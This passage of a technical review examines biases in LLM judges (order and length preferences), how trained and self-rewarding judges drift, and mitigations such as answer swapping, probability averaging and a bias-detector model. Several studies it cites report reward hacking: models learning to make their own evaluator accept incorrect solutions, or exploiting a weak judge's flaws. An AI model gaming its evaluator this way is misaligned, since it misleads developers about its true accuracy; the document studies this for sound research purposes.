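In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model improved an answer step by step, and a judge compared each version with the previous one ten times, with the two in random order. The judge's consistency fell from 100% to 80% within the first four refinements, probably because later versions differed less in quality. Some of the decline may be noise rather than an effect of order.

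A length preference can also return if the training data were balanced for length overall but not within each type of task. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of chat and mathematics pairs, and the longer answer wins 70% of the chat pairs and 30% of the mathematics pairs. A judge that learns both patterns will seem neutral on the same mixture, but it will favour longer answers when a developer uses it on chat alone.

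The patterns a judge learns from one model's solutions can change with a new model. If a weak model writes long, rambling solutions when it can't solve a problem, a judge trained on them learns to mark down long solutions. A stronger model may write long solutions when it checks its steps, and the judge would then mark down the better answer.

### Trained judges as narrow classifiers

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argued in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a general model into a "task-specific classifier", which sorts inputs like those in its training data but handles others poorly. They studied the open judges JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus.

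To test the idea, they trained three models on JudgeLM's data: a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna that wrote its verdicts, the same Vicuna with an output layer that only classified, and a DeBERTa model about 20 times smaller. Their accuracy on JudgeLM's test set was 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively, so the ability to write text added almost nothing on this test. The three models' verdicts also resembled one another far more than they resembled GPT-4's.

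The four judges did much worse on unfamiliar material. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the wrong answer looks better on the surface, their accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 46.8%, while GPT-4's ranged from 64.2% to 76.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges must have favored some feature of the wrong answers. Length may be part of the reason, but Huang and colleagues note that they did not assess position and verbosity bias separately. They also didn't test the judges' starting models on these pairs, so the scores don't show that training caused the problem.

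Nor is it unavoidable, since the judge that Park and colleagues trained partly on hard synthetic pairs did far better on LLMBar.

A judge can overfit even when its weights don't change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned only a judge's prompt. The judge then agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, it agreed on only about 41% of the other 39.

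### Answers from newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge trained on older models' answers can assess newer models' answers, whether the reverse works, and whether a judge can handle questions it did not see in training.

Nine models wrote the answers. On DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems, the four weaker models solved 17% to 26% of problems on a single attempt and the five stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. The stronger models are mostly newer, so their answers stand in for those of future models. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, so the judge could not use differences between models as a shortcut. GPT-4o wrote judgments for training, and the known solutions determined which were right.

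The researchers trained three judges on about 70,000 examples from either the weaker or the stronger models, and tested them on 2,500 pairs in both orders. The table gives position-consistent accuracy after DPO, on questions that were not in the training data:

| Judge | Training answers | Accuracy, weaker models' answers | Accuracy, stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
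| Llama 3.1 8B | Weaker models | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stronger models | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Weaker models | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| Ministral 8B | Stronger models | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral 24B | Weaker models | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 24B | Stronger models | 66.3% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues emphasise that every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers. But the untrained judges also lost about 3 to 5 points, so part of the drop is because stronger models' answers are harder to judge. Comparing two training sets on the same test avoids this problem. On the stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers did 4.3 to 7.0 points better than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. On the weaker models' answers, the difference was between −2.3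 and +0.7 points. Training on the stronger models' answers therefore works about as well for judging the older, weaker models, but training on the weaker models' answers works less well for judging the stronger ones.

Old training data is still quite useful. When the two Mistral models were trained on weaker models' answers, they improved on stronger models' answers about 86% as much as they did with up-to-date training. For Llama, the figure was a little under half.

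The gain from up-to-date answers was 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning alone and 4.0 to 7.6 points with supervised fine-tuning and DPO combined. The effects were generally smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, so a judge may go out of date faster in mathematics than in subjects that depend more on knowledge.

A developer might prefer to update an old judge rather than train a new one. The researchers gave the DPO judges one further round of training on stronger models' answers. On those answers, the updated judges still trailed the freshly trained ones by 3.7 to 4.3 points, and the update did not improve Ministral. These raw scores contradict the researchers' conclusion that the advantage of starting afresh largely disappeared. The comparison somewhat favors the fresh judges, because they had three passes through the new data and the updated judges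 had one.

These figures don't show whether position bias returned, because the study doesn't separate flips from consistent mistakes. They only set an upper limit on flips, since a judge that is right in both orders on 65.4% of pairs can flip on at most 34.6%. The study also doesn't measure length preference.

### Unfamiliar questions

The researchers collected new pairs of answers to questions that had appeared in training. The Mistral 24B judge trained with fine-tuning and DPO on stronger models' answers got 81.3% of these pairs right in both orders, but only 71.1% of pairs for unseen questions. Untrained judges did at most 1.7 points worse on the unseen questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

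The judge had probably learned the solutions to some training problems and could recognise a correct final answer without checking the reasoning. It can't do this with a new problem, so order or length may influence its verdict more. A developer who measures a judge's biases on its training questions could therefore underestimate them, even if all the answers are new.

### A model that trains on its own verdicts

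In the experiments so far, the training labels came from known solutions or an outside judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a single model write the answers, judge them and train on the result. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of judging. Then each round had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
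2. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, and the scores are averaged.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become the chosen and rejected answers for DPO, and the trained model starts the next round.

The model scores one answer at a time, so position bias does not affect the labels, but answer length can. The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters before the first round to 1,552 after it and 2,552 after the second.

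The model's judging appeared to improve at the same time. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. When the researchers compared answers themselves, they also preferred the later models. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful. But a judge can agree with people more often and still favour long answers too much. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have affected the win rates.

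*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives stronger evidence that repeated training can add useless length. It ran three rounds of DPO without any control on length. The answers included meaningless repetition and averaged about 5,600 characters, almost three times the length of GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate was only 12%, far below the raw win rate. Adding a length penalty to the training objective made the answers grow much less.

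### How a small preference compounds

Answers can keep getting longer over repeated self-training even if the judge's bias stays the same. If a constant preference makes answers 10% longer in each round, they are 61% longer after five rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's longer answers.

The preference can also grow. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers with probability $p = 0.55$, and the developer labels each pair by a majority vote of three judgments to reduce noise. The longer answer then wins with probability

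$$p' = 3p^2 - 2p^3 = 0.575.$$

If the next judge learns to reproduce these labels, it starts from 57.5%. Repeating the process gives:

| Round | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% |
| 1 | 57.5% |
| 2 | 61.1% |
| 3 | 66.4% |
| 4 | 73.7% |
| 5 | 82.9% |

With one judgment per pair, the preference would stay at 55%. Voting cancels random errors, but it also makes a slight preference more consistent. Averaging several scores has a similar effect.

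This calculation applies to a judge that trains on its own verdicts. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model instead trains on the answers it has chosen, so its preference as a judge could grow only indirectly. Wataoka and colleagues found a link between high scores and text that the judge can easily predict, which suggests one possible route. As a model learns to write long answers, they become more predictable to it and may score higher. Answer length grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, but the second round also used more pairs (6,942 compared with 3,964).

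### What slows the growth

Labels from a source without the preference can stop it. In the voting example, suppose a share $u$ of the labels comes from such a source. While the preference is small, its distance from 50% is multiplied in each round by about

$$1.5\,(1-u).$$

The preference shrinks if the factor by which voting amplifies it, multiplied by the share of labels the model produces itself, is below 1. With a factor of 1.5, more than a third of the labels must come from outside. With eleven votes per pair, the factor is 2.7 and the required share rises to 63%.

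In practice, a much smaller share has been enough to prevent a different failure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its own evaluator accept incorrect solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The right length for an answer is usually a matter of judgment, so there is often no true answer to give as there is in mathematics. Without an outside check, such failures can go unnoticed. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts until the judge accepted 94% of solutions, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

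Some biases grow more slowly over repeated training without any intervention. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracked a bias over five rounds of preference training. It grew quickly at first and then more slowly, because both answers in most pairs had come to share the biased feature and the labels no longer favoured it. Quality also improved more slowly. Length is less likely to level off this way, since one of two long answers is still usually longer.

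A developer can also choose pairs that counter the preference for longer answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the self-rewarding loop, starting from Llama 3 8B, and treated answers with similar scores as equally good. If the scores for a prompt range from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 10%, the chosen answer is the shortest of those that score at least 4.8, and the rejected answer is the longest of those that score 3.2 or less.

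Over four rounds, the average answer grew only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. When the researchers switched the rule off in the last round to test it, the average rose 7%, from 2,064 to 2,212 characters, instead of falling to 2,003. At that rate, answers would grow 31% over four rounds.

The rule changes the labels but not the judge's preference, so the developer has to apply it in every round. The right tolerance also varies. With a tolerance of 30%, this model's answers still grew by 3% in the last round. In a comparison model that had no training as a judge beyond the initial fine-tuning, the same tolerance shortened answers by 8% and lowered the raw win rate from 34.6% to 32.0%.

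A stricter option is to use only pairs of similar length. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) limited the length difference to 100 characters and kept only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, which left 307 of 382. This removes verdicts that change with answer order and large differences in length, but a judge that consistently favours slightly longer answers would still pass on that preference.

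Controlling length through rewards or penalties can cause new problems. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes three attempts to control how long a model reasons while it trains against a judge. Rewarding the shortest reasoning reduced its length to zero. Penalizing both very short and very long reasoning shortened it by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge wrote excessively long replies, and adding a length-based reward led it to exploit other weaknesses. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge may help more than a penalty.

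### Order bias in the model that judges the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also trained the model to judge. The model wrote eleven judgments of an answer, then acted as a "meta-judge" and compared them in pairs. The best and worst judgments became the chosen and rejected examples for DPO. To counter position bias, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and gave less weight to wins from the favoured position.

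By the paper's measure, the meta-judge's bias toward the first position nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 68.1% after one round of training. It rose from 47.8% to 87.8% when the two judgments gave the same score, and from 41.1% to 56.2% when their scores differed. If the overall figures are weighted averages of these, the share of same-score pairs fell from about 42% to 38%, so the increase didn't come from a larger share of close comparisons.

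The method's design suggests why the precautions failed. If the meta-judge picks the first judgment in both orders, each judgment gets one win with the same weight, so the position bias cancels out of the labels. But the model trains only on answers and judgments of answers, so nothing in the training data penalises a meta-judgment that depends on order. The model can therefore become more biased even when the labels are corrected.

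The meta-judge also came to choose the judgment with the higher score more often, in 97.7% of comparisons, up from 63.0%. Training on its choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge for only two of the four rounds, and they report that position bias hindered further improvement in the third.

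The meta-judge also preferred longer judgments, and the researchers discarded pairs in which the chosen judgment was too long. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reported a related problem when it rewarded a judge for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, the judge repeated identical critiques and its output became excessively long. The reward for similarity rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell.

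The more recent *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of answers about images for four rounds on its own synthetic pairs. Accuracy again rose, by about 10% in the first round and 3% per round after that, but the experiment did not track order or length bias. As in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the judge trained only on pairs it had judged correctly, and the share it could use rose from 19% to 43%. Because the training set changed from round to round, a developer who had balanced the lengths and verdicts in the first round would have to check them again in each later one.

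## What can be corrected without retraining the judge?

Many LLM judges are commercial models that only their makers can retrain. Their users can still change the order of the answers, the prompt, and how they read the output, or have a second model check the verdict. Most of these methods reduce the effects of position bias but do nothing about a preference for longer answers.

### Swapping or shuffling the answers

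Zheng and colleagues proposed a swap-and-tie rule in 2023 and used it in their experiments. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and an answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. Any other result counts as a tie, so an answer can't win just because of its position.

The rule doubles the number of judgments and discards information about close pairs. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 73% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The two verdicts will often disagree, and the rule will then record a tie, even though the judge picks the better answer 57% of the time on average.

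Zheng and colleagues also suggested judging each pair only once, in random order, which takes fewer judge calls. Each verdict is still as biased as before, so this doesn't help someone who needs to know which of two particular answers is better. But over many pairs, each model gets the favoured position about equally often. Suppose two models are equally good and the judge picks the first answer two times out of three. In 100 comparisons, a model will typically come first between 45 and 55 times, which shifts its win rate by less than 2 points. With only ten comparisons, the typical shift is about 5 points. Putting each model first in exactly half of the comparisons avoids this shift.

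When a leaderboard has plenty of questions, it is usually better to judge answers to a new question than to judge the same pair again in reverse order. Two verdicts on one pair mostly agree, so the second adds little to the estimate of the win rate.

### Examples and instructions in the prompt

Another approach is few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sample judgments, one where A was better, one where B was better and one tie. This raised GPT-4's consistency on their 80 pairs of similar answers from 65.0% to 77.5%, a gain of ten pairs. They warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy, and that the examples could introduce new biases. For instance, the sample tie may have led GPT-4 to declare more ties, and a judge that always declares a tie is perfectly consistent. The longer prompts also made each call cost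 four times as much, which is more than judging both orders costs.

Telling a judge to avoid a bias seems to have little effect. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B explicit instructions to avoid bias. Its position-consistent accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.8%, and its accuracy on pairs in which the wrong answer was much longer rose from 56.2% to 57.6%.

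Soumik compared several methods on the same 400 MT-Bench pairs. A judge's verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label exactly, including ties. One prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Another required scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. On its own, this rubric changed agreement by at most 2.2 points. The combined method used the analysis, the rubric and the swap-and-tie rule.

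| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap-and-tie | Written reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined method added 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gains remained significant after correcting for the study's 20 comparisons, but Llama's gain of 4.5 points did not. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, though a test of this size would probably miss a gain of less than 4 or 5 points. Soumik estimates that the combined method costs about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4.

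Much of the benefit of swapping comes from ties. People called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, but Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 17 ties with the plain prompt. Swapping raised this to 51. If the judge's first verdict stays the same, the swap-and-tie rule can only turn a win into a tie, so it can improve agreement only on pairs that people also called ties. Claude Sonnet 4 already called 98 ties, but often on the wrong pairs, so swapping hardly helped. Written reasoning cut its ties to 14 and raised its agreement by 7.3 points.

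On LLMBar, where every pair has a winner, the swap-and-tie rule lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik therefore advises against swapping on such material. However, the drop doesn't show that swapping makes the judge worse, because the scoring makes a loss almost inevitable. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so under the rule a judge gets credit only for pairs it gets right in both orders, and these can't outnumber the pairs it gets right in either order alone. If a tie earned half a point, a judge that never declared ties itself would score the average of its accuracies in the two orders.

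Like written reasoning alone, the combined method may increase verbosity bias. On Soumik's padded answers, the preference for the longer version rose to +0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.28 for GPT-4o, the two judges that had shown no clear preference with the plain prompt. It also rose for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fell only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to +0.32. The estimates of these changes are imprecise, but a rubric that rewards completeness and depth could plausibly increase the preference for longer answers. None of Soumik's methods reduced that preference in all the judges.

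### Written reasoning and extreme order effects

Written reasoning can also make a judge's response to the order of the answers more extreme. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much a judge's probabilities changed when they swapped the answers. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal from certainty about one answer to certainty about the other.

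On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average change was almost the same with written reasoning (0.086) as without it (0.087), but its average squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and only 0.037 without. Squaring leaves changes of 0 and 1 as they are and shrinks everything in between. With reasoning, the two averages are nearly equal, so almost all the change came from complete reversals, on roughly 8% to 9% of pairs. Without reasoning, the judge shifted by smaller amounts on more pairs.

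A likely explanation is that the judge commits to one line of argument as it writes. Once it has written a paragraph on why answer A is more detailed, it is almost certain to output the letter A, even if it initially had only a slight preference for A.

Soumik's tie counts give little reason to think that longer reasoning generally reduces flips. He suggests that his combined prompt makes verdicts more consistent across orders, because Claude Sonnet 4 ended with fewer ties than under swapping alone (50 compared with 131), but Claude had declared many of those ties itself. The combined method produced more ties than swapping alone for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and the same number for GPT-4o.

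Leaving out the reasoning can raise or lower a judge's accuracy. In pairwise comparisons on RewardBench, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate without it (90.5% compared with 88.6%), but Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate (68.6% compared with 74.2%). A small judge may need to write out a comparison before it can pick the better answer.

### Reading the probabilities

A user can keep more information from a swapped comparison by averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner. In the earlier example, the better answer gets a probability of 73% in one order and 40% in the other. The swap-and-tie rule usually records a tie, while the average of 57% identifies the better answer. In the order-effect model, the average understates the margin but always favours the answer the judge prefers on content.

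Wang and colleagues tested averaging a judge's probabilities across both answer orders before choosing a verdict, instead of choosing a verdict in each order and then combining the two. The judges wrote an explanation and could then prefer either answer or call a tie. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. A tie earned half a point, so the improvement means that the judge's relative confidence in the two orders usually pointed to the right answer. GPT-4o's verdicts in the two orders contradicted each other far less often, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

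Forcing a winner on every pair hides how uncertain some of these verdicts are. For Llama 3.1 8B, it increased the mean squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, even though accuracy was higher. Keeping the average as a probability reduced the error to 0.222.

The same idea helps with pointwise scoring, where judges often give two answers the same score. A judge might give one answer a 7 with 60% probability and an 8 with 40%, and give the other a 7 with 60% and a 6 with 40%. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. When Llama 3.1 8B scored answers from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. Comparing average scores instead gave the right answer on 69% of those pairs, and overall accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

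Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, needs only one judgment per answer, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 sampled scores to break ties. But it requires access to those probabilities, and it helps less when written reasoning has already made the judge nearly certain of a score. It also doesn't correct for length, because a judge that prefers a longer answer will give it a higher average too.

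### A second model that checks the verdict

Yang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) leave the judge unchanged and train a second model to check it. Their Reasoning-based Bias Detector takes the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes an analysis and labels the verdict as biased or unbiased. If the verdict is labeled biased, the judge receives the analysis and evaluates the answers again. This can repeat until the detector finds no bias, up to a fixed number of rounds.

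To train it, Yang and colleagues altered test questions in ways that might mislead a judge. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the original question but wrong on the altered one. A teacher model then explained each case, and they kept the explanations whose conclusions matched the known label. The resulting 1,670 examples covered four biases, including bandwagon bias (a tendency to follow a stated majority) and sentiment bias (a preference for a cheerful tone).

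The 8-billion-parameter detector was tested with eight judges. The table's last column gives the change in the share of questions that each judge got right in both versions. For position bias, this share is the position-consistent accuracy.

| Bias | Change to the test question | Accuracy, points | Right in both versions, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | The correct solution loses its working and keeps only the final answer | +37.2 | +26.2 |
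| Position | The answers change places | +0.8 | +7.2 |
| Bandwagon | A note claims that 90% of people prefer the worse answer | +9.9 | +4.1 |
| Sentiment | The correct answer sounds sad or frustrated, the others cheerful | +8.5 | +5.9 |

Yang and colleagues report average gains of 18.5 points in accuracy and 10.9 in consistency. The accuracy figure leaves out position bias, and including it would lower the average to about 14 points. Verbosity accounts for most of the remaining gain.

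A weaker preference for length probably explains only part of the gain on verbosity. The questions are school mathematics problems, and the detector is a reasoning model that can work on them itself. With the detector's help, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.2% to 92.0% on the altered pairs. But it was right in both versions on only 44.0% of pairs, so it can't have been right on more than 52% of the originals, where the two answers were closer in length. Removing a preference for length would hardly lift such a judge to 92%, so the detector must also have helped it with the mathematics. Similarly, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's yes-or-no label, and to 91.2% when it received the full analysis.

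In these verbosity tests the wrong answer is always the longer one, so a detector could succeed by objecting whenever the judge picks the longer answer. Yang and colleagues checked for this with pairs in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector trained only on labels fell to zero accuracy, but one trained on written explanations remained accurate. This is good evidence that the explanations helped prevent over-correction.

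The gains were much smaller on other test sets. With the 8B detector, the judges' average accuracy in the verbosity tests rose from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar and from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench. With the 14B detector, it reached 79.2% and 77.3%. Position bias is also hard to detect with this method, because the detector receives the answers in only one order and can't check whether the verdict flips when they are swapped. It can only look for signs that the verdict is wrong.

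The 8B detector adds about 1.5 seconds and $0.0024 per comparison. Some judges keep their original verdict despite its feedback, and larger ones such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did so more often. In the paper's preprint, up to five rounds of feedback raised average accuracy from 75.7% to 79.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 73.9% to 77.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

### When to combine these methods with training

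Judging each pair in both orders exposes every flip, even on unfamiliar questions or answers from new models. Training reduces flips but doesn't eliminate them, even with a consistency reward. However, the swap-and-tie rule can't increase the number of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. Training can, by making the judge better at recognising the better answer.

Swapping and averaging also miss consistent mistakes, including those caused by a preference for length. Length-controlled win rates can adjust a leaderboard, but they don't correct the individual verdicts a developer might use as training labels. Correcting those verdicts requires a judge that is better at ignoring padding, or a check such as the detector.

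Yang and colleagues compared Skywork's trained judge, which is based on Llama 3.1 70B, with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B that used the detector. The two had similar position-consistent accuracy, at 60.6% and 61.4% respectively. On the verbosity pairs, accuracy was 59.2% for the trained judge and 94.0% with the detector, but the detector had an advantage because its training included pairs of the same kind. The detector is a trained model too, and its performance may also decline on unfamiliar material.

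Averaging probabilities is worth adding to a trained judge that still flips often. Prometheus 2 7B, for example, scored 51.5% on MT-Bench when Wang and colleagues combined its two verdicts and 75.4% when they averaged its probabilities. But the averaged score fell to 33.4% when the judge gave no written reasoning.

A consistency reward is less useful when the user already judges both orders. With it, the 8B version of J1 left fewer pairs undecided, but its verdicts on the decided pairs were correct 62% of the time instead of 65%. That is a reasonable trade for someone who needs a winner on most pairs, but not for someone who can send the undecided ones to a person.
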